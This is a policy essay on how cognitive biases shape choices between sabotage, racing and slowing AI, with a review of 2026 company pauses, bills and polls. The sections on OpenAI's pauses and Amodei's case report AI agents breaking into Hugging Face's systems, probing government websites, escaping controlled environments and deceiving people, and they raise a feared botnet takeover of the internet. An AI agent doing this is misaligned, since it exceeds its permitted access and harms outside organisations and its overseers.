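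People also overestimate how obvious their own intentions are. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War, thought China had no reason to doubt the peaceful intentions of the United Nations forces advancing towards its border. China had warned that it would intervene, and it did, with several hundred thousand troops. American officials who consider their AI projects plainly defensive may likewise see no need to offer the reassurance that Patell and Guest recommend.

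The illusion of control is the belief that one's actions influence an outcome more than they do. In one experiment, people pressed a button to try to make a particular colour appear on a screen. They thought they had considerable control even when a computer chose the colour. Sabotage may give a government a similar feeling of control, because the government chooses the target, the method and the date, whereas an agreement clearly depends on the rival's cooperation. But the result of sabotage also depends on the rival, which can rebuild, hide its work or retaliate. Sabotage may also appeal because of action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over doing nothing.

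The bias most directly relevant to negotiations is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an offer because a rival made it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by the Israeli government, and the participants rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians. Kahneman and Renshon's argument implies that if Beijing proposed a joint slowdown, Washington might undervalue terms it would have been happy to propose itself. Some suspicion is sensible, because a rival will usually propose terms that suit it. Negotiators could reduce the bias by having a neutral country draft the agreement, or by judging the terms before they learn who wrote them.

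Even a fair agreement may look unfair to both sides, because each feels its own concessions as losses and the other's as gains. If the United States and China each cut the computing power they use for training by 10 per cent, each may think it has given up more than it received.

Kahneman and Renshon also discuss pseudo-certainty, which means treating something as certain when it is certain only if an earlier event happens. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage of a game. They had to choose beforehand between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 at that stage, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Others chose directly between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. The overall odds and prizes were the same, but only 42 per cent of this group chose the $30.

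Israeli hawks in the 1970s argued against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because Israel would need it if another war broke out. That was probably true, but returning it also made a war less likely, and the two countries have been at peace since. People make a similar argument when they say a government will regret its restraint if its rival builds superintelligence first. They leave out how likely the rival is to succeed, and whether an attack now would make a war more likely.

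### The closing window

Racetrack bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who have lost money judge each bet by whether it could get them back to where they started. Someone who has lost $140 may bet $10 at odds of 15 to 1 because it is the only remaining chance to break even.

A government that thinks it has only months before a rival wins the AI race may feel much the same. It may also have a logical reason to reject slower options. In the earlier comparison, sabotage was worth 2 units and an agreement 8, minus a loss of 3. If the government bears that loss even when diplomats run out of time, sabotage becomes the better choice once their chance of finishing in time falls below 62.5 per cent. The choice can therefore depend almost entirely on how long officials think they have.

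Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect this within a decade. Shorter timelines are a good reason to prepare sooner, but estimates that can change by many years in a short time are a poor basis for an irreversible act.

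Fear can also stop people from looking for alternatives. In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and told some of them they might receive electric shocks. Although there was no time limit, the threatened students chose an answer before looking at all the options more often than the others did. Kahneman and Renshon also cite research showing that stress makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even when the control is illusory and the results are worse.

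Time pressure by itself has less predictable effects, and may not always lead people to take bigger risks. In an experiment that Martin Kocher and colleagues published in 2013, people normally gambled to avoid losses but became more cautious when they had only a few seconds to choose. The experiment has limited relevance to a government with six months to decide, which has plenty of time to compare its options.

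The Cuban missile crisis suggests how much a few extra days can matter. When President Kennedy learnt on 16 October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and many of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. They had almost a week to discuss the options in secret, and he chose a naval blockade instead. He later said that he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he'd had to act in the first 24 hours. An AI crisis might leave less time. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders would have to decide quickly while coping with huge amounts of AI-generated data, and that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make them quick to use force.

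People have been wrong before about what would happen if they didn't act in time. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly agreed with them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but the war they thought inevitable never happened. This may have been partly luck, but those who wanted to attack had also overlooked deterrence and arms control, which became much more important after 1949.

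Anyone who thinks only months remain should look for peaceful measures that work within months. A short joint pause or an agreement to share warnings of dangerous incidents might be possible long before a full treaty. These measures might fail, but governments could try them without giving up other options.

### Do leaders make these mistakes?

Most of these experiments used students or other members of the public, who had little at stake. Leaders have advisers, intelligence reports and more experience, which may make them less biased. Kahneman and Renshon mention that people who had traded sports memorabilia for years were less likely than others to overvalue things just because they owned them. But traders make hundreds of deals and quickly learn which were mistakes. Few leaders ever decide whether to start a war, so they have less opportunity to learn in this way.

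The available studies give little reason to think that politicians and professionals avoid these biases. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were strongly influenced by framing and were more inclined than other citizens to keep investing in something that was failing. They also stuck more to the status quo, which would usually weigh against attacking. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria also blamed their enemies' hostile acts on character and paid little attention to circumstances.

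Group discussion doesn't seem to correct these biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases including reactive devaluation and gambling to avoid losses. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because his invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that discussion with his advisers was unlikely to prevent this.

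Advisers' own views may still matter. Kertzer and his co-authors (2022) presented a dataset of 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with estimates of how hawkish 1,073 of the participants were. They argue that advisers' attitudes to force influence what the country does, even though the president has the final say. This is valuable evidence about real decisions, but an adviser can be hawkish without being biased.

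Doves also make mistakes, and may be too optimistic about a treaty or avoid thinking about an enemy's preparations for war. Status quo bias and omission bias would both usually discourage sabotage, and neither appears to be weak. Kahneman and Renshon say they noticed the hawkish pattern by chance while listing biases, found no deep reason for it, and don't claim it has no exceptions. They also admit that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision. Their argument is a good reason to check a hawk's estimates carefully, but it can't show that hawks win too often overall.

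A hostile reading of a rival can also be correct. Kahneman and Renshon cite the 1930s, when many politicians excused Hitler's aggression as a response to Germany's treatment after the First World War. An American official who distrusts China's promises about AI may be right. To find out, the official would need evidence that would look different if China were sincere, such as whether it accepts inspections that would expose cheating.

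### Racing instead of attacking

Nearly all of these errors can also lead a government or company to race. A government that fears falling behind can gamble by cutting safety tests instead of sabotaging its rival. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Patell and Guest warn that fear of American power might lead other governments to develop AI more recklessly.

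Companies are particularly likely to race, because sabotage is a crime and racing is legal. Kahneman and Renshon cite research showing that most firms took more investment risks when they were losing money or missing their targets. An AI company that has fallen behind may therefore be more willing than the leader to release a poorly tested model. In another study, small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or higher, but only about a third of small businesses succeed. If several AI companies each think they will probably win, most of them must be wrong.

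Hostile readings of competitors' motives and reactive devaluation make an agreement look worthless, so racing becomes more likely. A company may assume that its competitors would cheat on a joint pause, or dismiss a competitor's proposal as an attempt to catch up. The illusion of control also makes racing more likely if the company's engineers overestimate how well they can manage a dangerous model.

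Overconfidence can favour either racing or sabotage. A government that overrates its researchers expects to win without attacking anyone, while one that overrates its hackers but doubts it can catch up is more likely to choose sabotage. Believing that the chance to act will soon be gone makes both more attractive, but racing is easier to begin because it requires no decision to harm anyone and is much like what the company or government was already doing.

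## What companies, governments and voters have chosen

In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Company policy allowed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, deliberately weaken the model or postpone the release. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei found the decision "painful". The public had only the company's account of the test results.

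### Promises to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safety measures. In a September 2026 statement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted this promise alongside later ones by Meta, to "stop development", and OpenAI, to "halt further development". It accused all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to back up their words.

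In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In place of the promise, it offered published risk reports and safety plans.

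This makes Alexander's race objection company policy. The old promise depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, which the company could at least test, but the new one also depends on how far ahead the company is. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met. Outsiders can't check whether it has been met because they don't know what rivals have yet to release. In the company's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and governments that know this have more reason to write laws.

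### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems. The first attack was on Hugging Face in July, and in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month it paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

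Accounts of what triggered the second pause differ. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links it to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press points to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says only that it paused for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".

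OpenAI's leaders chose a response between stopping only the training run in which an agent had misbehaved and withdrawing models that customers were already using. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so there was independent evidence that something had gone badly wrong. Outsiders knew far less about the pauses, because the training happens on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI, in turn, says it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

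### Amodei's case for slowing but not stopping

The attack on Hugging Face also influenced a competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the industry down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack had persuaded Amodei that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every leading company to behave as if the attack had happened to it.

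Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause, and it's a good argument about research. It's a weaker criticism of the 2023 letter, because legislators and inspectors could have used the time even if researchers couldn't.

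His September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes agreements between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

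On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had also held back the general release of some new models.

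Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right. If Anthropic leads a competitor by three months, delaying its next model by six weeks might halve that lead while barely slowing the industry as a whole, which would give everyone else very little extra time.

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible" as well as undesirable, but his three reasons (authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely) all support the second claim. The concern about rivals might also explain why he thinks a pause infeasible, if he expects China to refuse, but then it counts only against a pause that leaves China out. A joint pause that inspectors could verify wouldn't let China build AI first. Amodei would still have his other two reasons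 for opposing it. People who want a halt disagree with him most about whether companies can build AI safely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has little choice about that last reason, because only a belief that careful management can make the risks acceptable would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, Amodei tells them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doubts that the better practices are worth the faster development,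 because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence.

### A limit on how capable AI becomes

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people, whereas most of Amodei's measures concern how fast AI improves. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

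Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", because he loves technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He had been moving this way since September, when he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development. That month, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

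OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has started publishing its own figures, but they come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

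The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A low limit could halt development until companies met the conditions for going further, while a very high one might never stop anybody. The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies block the training or release of a model, while OpenAI writes mainly about standards that developers would share. OpenAI also says that society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but doesn't explain how society would do so.

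### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that companies announce such steps because they are good for business. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, makes this case in detail. Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as one of the risks to investors. The shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later the delay was the centrepiece of an essay about responsibility. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before the listing. The post argues that Anthropic delayed a training run nobody outside the company could see, while the products that bring in money arrived on schedule.

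The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many product and financial events that autumn. *Same Song, New Ticker* lists four, on 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. Of the 91 days in September, October and November, 79 fell within two weeks of at least one of them, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 87 per cent chance of looking suspicious.

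The share price doesn't clearly show what investors thought of the delay either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, which suggests investors weren't very worried about losing six weeks. But some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, because a company that compiles stock indexes was adding Anthropic to them at the close of trading that day. The shares had also fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

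There is better evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. That delay lasted nearly three times as long as the later one and received much less publicity, which is hard to explain if publicity was the purpose. But only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

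The charge is more persuasive for legislation. A company that has raised $81 billion can easily absorb government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, but these would be harder on a smaller one trying to catch up. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

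That essay also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, which would be odd for a company that wanted only protection. A self-interested company could make the same proposal as a sincere one and still be right that everyone should slow down. In practice, its motives matter less than whether someone else can check what it does. The 14-day waiting period exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts. Embedded evaluators could judge this, but Amodei hasn't said that anyone will check compliance with the waiting period. He does write that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

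### The White House and Beijing

President Trump has mostly declined to make the companies slow down. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day Altman and Amodei told the Security Council they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports.

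Trump had other options. In June he had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before releasing them. In September ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Two of the bills before Congress would regulate AI without directly slowing its development. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

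Instead, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it does not limit how fast any company may develop AI. Amodei says it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If the auditors publish their findings, outsiders may learn more than they do now.

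The administration mainly argues that regulation would hold back American innovation, and others add that China would gain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the point about China. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), and they may also steal American models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. An American slowdown wouldn't hold back a rival that had caught up and was making its own discoveries.

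Trump has been more willing to talk to China than to restrain American companies. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called an AI dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel. The channel could help if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face escaped in one country and damaged computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for sabotage. But neither government has promised to slow AI development or accepted inspections.

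### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than any of these measures. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House bill's pause would generally apply to any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the bill would cover less powerful models than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that wasn't already public. Taken literally, these rules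 might prevent them from retraining a public model to correct a dangerous fault.

The bill's pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That endpoint is clearer than waiting for a scientific breakthrough, but it gives the president a great deal of power over how long the pause lasts. An administration could shorten it by appointing people quickly and having them write weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

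The permanent ban may also cover more than its title implies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would be force under domestic law, and it differs from sabotage because companies would know the rules beforehand.

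Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The sponsors want the United States to stop first, whether or not China does, then seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Under the payoffs in Grace's games, stopping first makes sense only if others are likely to follow or if the danger from American development is very high.

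By early November neither bill had left committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could veto either bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A narrower bill on audits or shutdown ability has a better chance, since both ideas already have Republican sponsors.

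### What voters say

American voters seem more willing to slow AI than their president is, though their answers depend on the question. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping government rules on AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup described the drawback of slower development only in general terms, and people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a delayed cancer treatment.

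Competition with China seems to reduce support for caution. In an AI Policy Institute poll that *Time* reported in July 2024, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Caution still led, but with much less support, when another question asked more directly about beating China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23 per cent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

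The two questions differed in other ways too, so China may not explain the whole gap. A better test would ask randomly chosen groups the same question with or without the sentence about China. Who paid for a poll also matters. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published another survey in October 2025, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that companies shouldn't develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't develop it at all. That figure combines supporters of a conditional halt with supporters of a permanent ban, who would want quite different laws.

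All these polls came before the incidents of 2026. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, which found support for mandatory safety standards, is more recent but also predates the attack on Hugging Face. None shows how many people would change their vote over AI. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that 80 per cent of voters hold if nearly all of them care more about prices or immigration.

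People vote over data centres, but often for reasons that have little to do with the dangers of AI. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were also an issue. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great benefits could have voted the same way to avoid higher electricity bills.

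Some politicians have linked slowing AI with local objections to data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centres until certain conditions are met, including no increase in consumers' electricity bills, no harm to the environment, approval by local people, union labour and no public subsidies. Such a moratorium could slow AI by limiting computing power, but a company could meet all these conditions and then use the building to train a dangerous model. Campaigners for an AI slowdown may find allies among people who live near data centres, but may lose them if a developer offers to pay for its own power station.

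### Partial measures and conditions on rivals

Most of the decisions stopped one part of AI development while the rest went on.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Condition on rivals | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Nothing | All development | It would pause only with a significant lead | The policy's text, but not the size of the lead |
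| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Some training, then training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products; the release of Astra between the pauses | None, though it wants shared standards | The July attack, but little about the pauses |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of one pretraining run | Other research and product releases | None | The disclosure in its prospectus, but not the dates |
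| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security work | None; a longer wait would bind everyone by law | Little, unless evaluators report on it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | All development | Six companies signed together | Whatever the external auditors publish |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not passed) | All training above 10²⁵ operations | Use of models already released | None, though it seeks foreign agreements | Company systems and staff, through federal regulators |

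Incidents prompted decision-makers to act but didn't determine what they did. After the same attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training, Amodei asked for new laws, and Trump signed an agreement that nobody can enforce. Simonson's compromise effect might help explain why so many decision-makers chose a middle option, but competition is a simpler explanation. A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of doing so but shares the safety benefit with everyone, including its competitors.

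This would also explain why companies call for more caution than they practice. Anthropic's own waiting period, for example, is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. Global News attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. A sincere company and a cynical one might both behave this way, so the gap is poor evidence of hypocrisy. It would be a better test if Congress seriously considered a law requiring the longer wait, because a sincere company would then lobby for it.

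None of these decisions involved a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing should make a mistaken attack less likely. But governments would keep any plan for sabotage secret. Suppose there was an even chance that officials had seriously considered sabotage, and a 10 per cent chance that such a discussion would become public within a year. A year without disclosure would then lower the estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. Historians learnt much of what they know about American plans to attack China's nuclear programme from documents that the government declassified decades later.

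## Methods that put the options to the same test

Officials may question a slowdown closely but accept a plan for sabotage after one briefing, or the other way round. Philosophers, psychologists and intelligence officers have developed methods for comparing options more fairly, most of them simple enough to use in a single meeting. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from studies of students and ordinary workplaces, and nobody seems to have tested any of them on a real decision about slowing AI.

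### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, a paper on human enhancement, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would presumably object to lowering it too. People who object to both must believe that we already have about the best amount of intelligence, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

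The test works for anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad considers a change in the other. If that also seems bad, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view. The reasoning is that small changes in both directions make things worse at only a few of the possible levels, so the present level is unlikely to be one of them.

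An analyst can apply the test to AI by asking someone who opposes slower progress whether faster progress would be better. If they say yes, they pass. They may still be wrong, but not because they are attached to the present speed. Economists might well say yes, since those who study innovation usually worry that new technology arrives too slowly (Gans 2024). Someone who says no needs a reason to think that today's speed is the best one.

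It is hard to argue that today's speed of AI development is the best one, because nobody chose it and it keeps changing. If development sped up around the summer of 2026, as Amodei thinks, anyone who was happy with the speed that spring should now want it to slow down, or explain why the best speed rose at the same time.

One possible answer is that there are dangers on both sides. Faster development leaves less time for safety tests, while slower development might let a hostile rival win. Some speed in between is then best, but it will be today's speed only if the two dangers happen to balance. Suppose that the chance of a disastrous accident is *a* at today's speed and rises in proportion to speed, while the chance that the rival wins is *b* and falls in the same proportion. At *s* times today's speed, the total risk is roughly

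*a* × *s* + *b*/*s*

which is lowest when *s* = √(*b*/*a*). If *a* and *b* are both 10 per cent, today's speed is the best. If *a* is really 20 per cent, the best speed is about 71 per cent of today's. But moving to it would lower the total risk only from 30 to about 28 per cent, so even a modest cost of changing speed could be a good reason not to bother.

Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a legitimate reason to keep things as they are. Their example is the United States, which might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Slowing AI would leave some companies with data centres they had no use for and contracts they couldn't fulfil. But these costs come once, while a safer speed could keep reducing the danger for years. A temporary slowdown is less favourable in this respect, because companies have to adjust both when it begins and when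 it ends.

Competition between companies is a flawed guide to the right speed for AI, because it rewards profit, and an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Someone might still argue that competition may have found the right speed, just as natural selection has presumably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. But Bostrom and Ord point out a similar flaw in natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, even if it doesn't make them happy.

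A third answer is that any change with unknown effects is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if a change's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Supporters of a halt also have to weigh risks on both sides. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on technological risk, warns against assuming that a society which stops developing technology will be safe, and describes the choice as "a risk-risk tradeoff".

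The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that people can meet its demand for a justification in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they believed. Bostrom and Ord do acknowledge that the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to include the best one. A person can therefore consistently oppose both a worldwide halt and a tenfold acceleration, but rejecting every small change in either direction is much harder to justify.

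### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test that takes transition costs and risk into account from the start. In their example, a poison in the water supply is going to slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy could permanently raise intelligence enough to cancel the damage, and most people would surely accept it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If that outcome is good, the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

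Suppose a discovery is about to double the speed of AI progress, and a legislature could cancel this by limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Someone who likes today's speed should support the limits. A few years later, the discovery stops speeding up progress, so progress will fall to half of today's speed unless the legislature lifts the limits. If this person would rather keep the limits, they have a reason to support such limits today, even without the discovery.

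The first half of this story resembles the recent acceleration that Amodei describes, some of which his speed limits on recursive self-improvement would cancel.

The second half of the test is less persuasive here than in the original. Poisoning the water to keep people as they are would be absurd, but governments often repeal rules that have served their purpose. Bostrom and Ord allow for this with the example of height: if something threatened to make everyone shorter, people might reasonably take growth hormone, then stop when the threat had passed. Similarly, someone who would lift the limits on AI research after the surge is consistent. The test shows inconsistency only in people who would keep the limits once they had them but refuse to introduce them.

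### Judging options together or alone

Governments often consider one proposal at a time. A committee may debate a pause in March and an export ban in June without comparing them. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see the options side by side, and they may rank them differently than when they judged each one alone.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White about a dispute between neighbours. Participants imagined being one of the neighbours and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, while another gave each of them $500. When participants saw both, 75 per cent found the $600 settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated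 the equal one higher.

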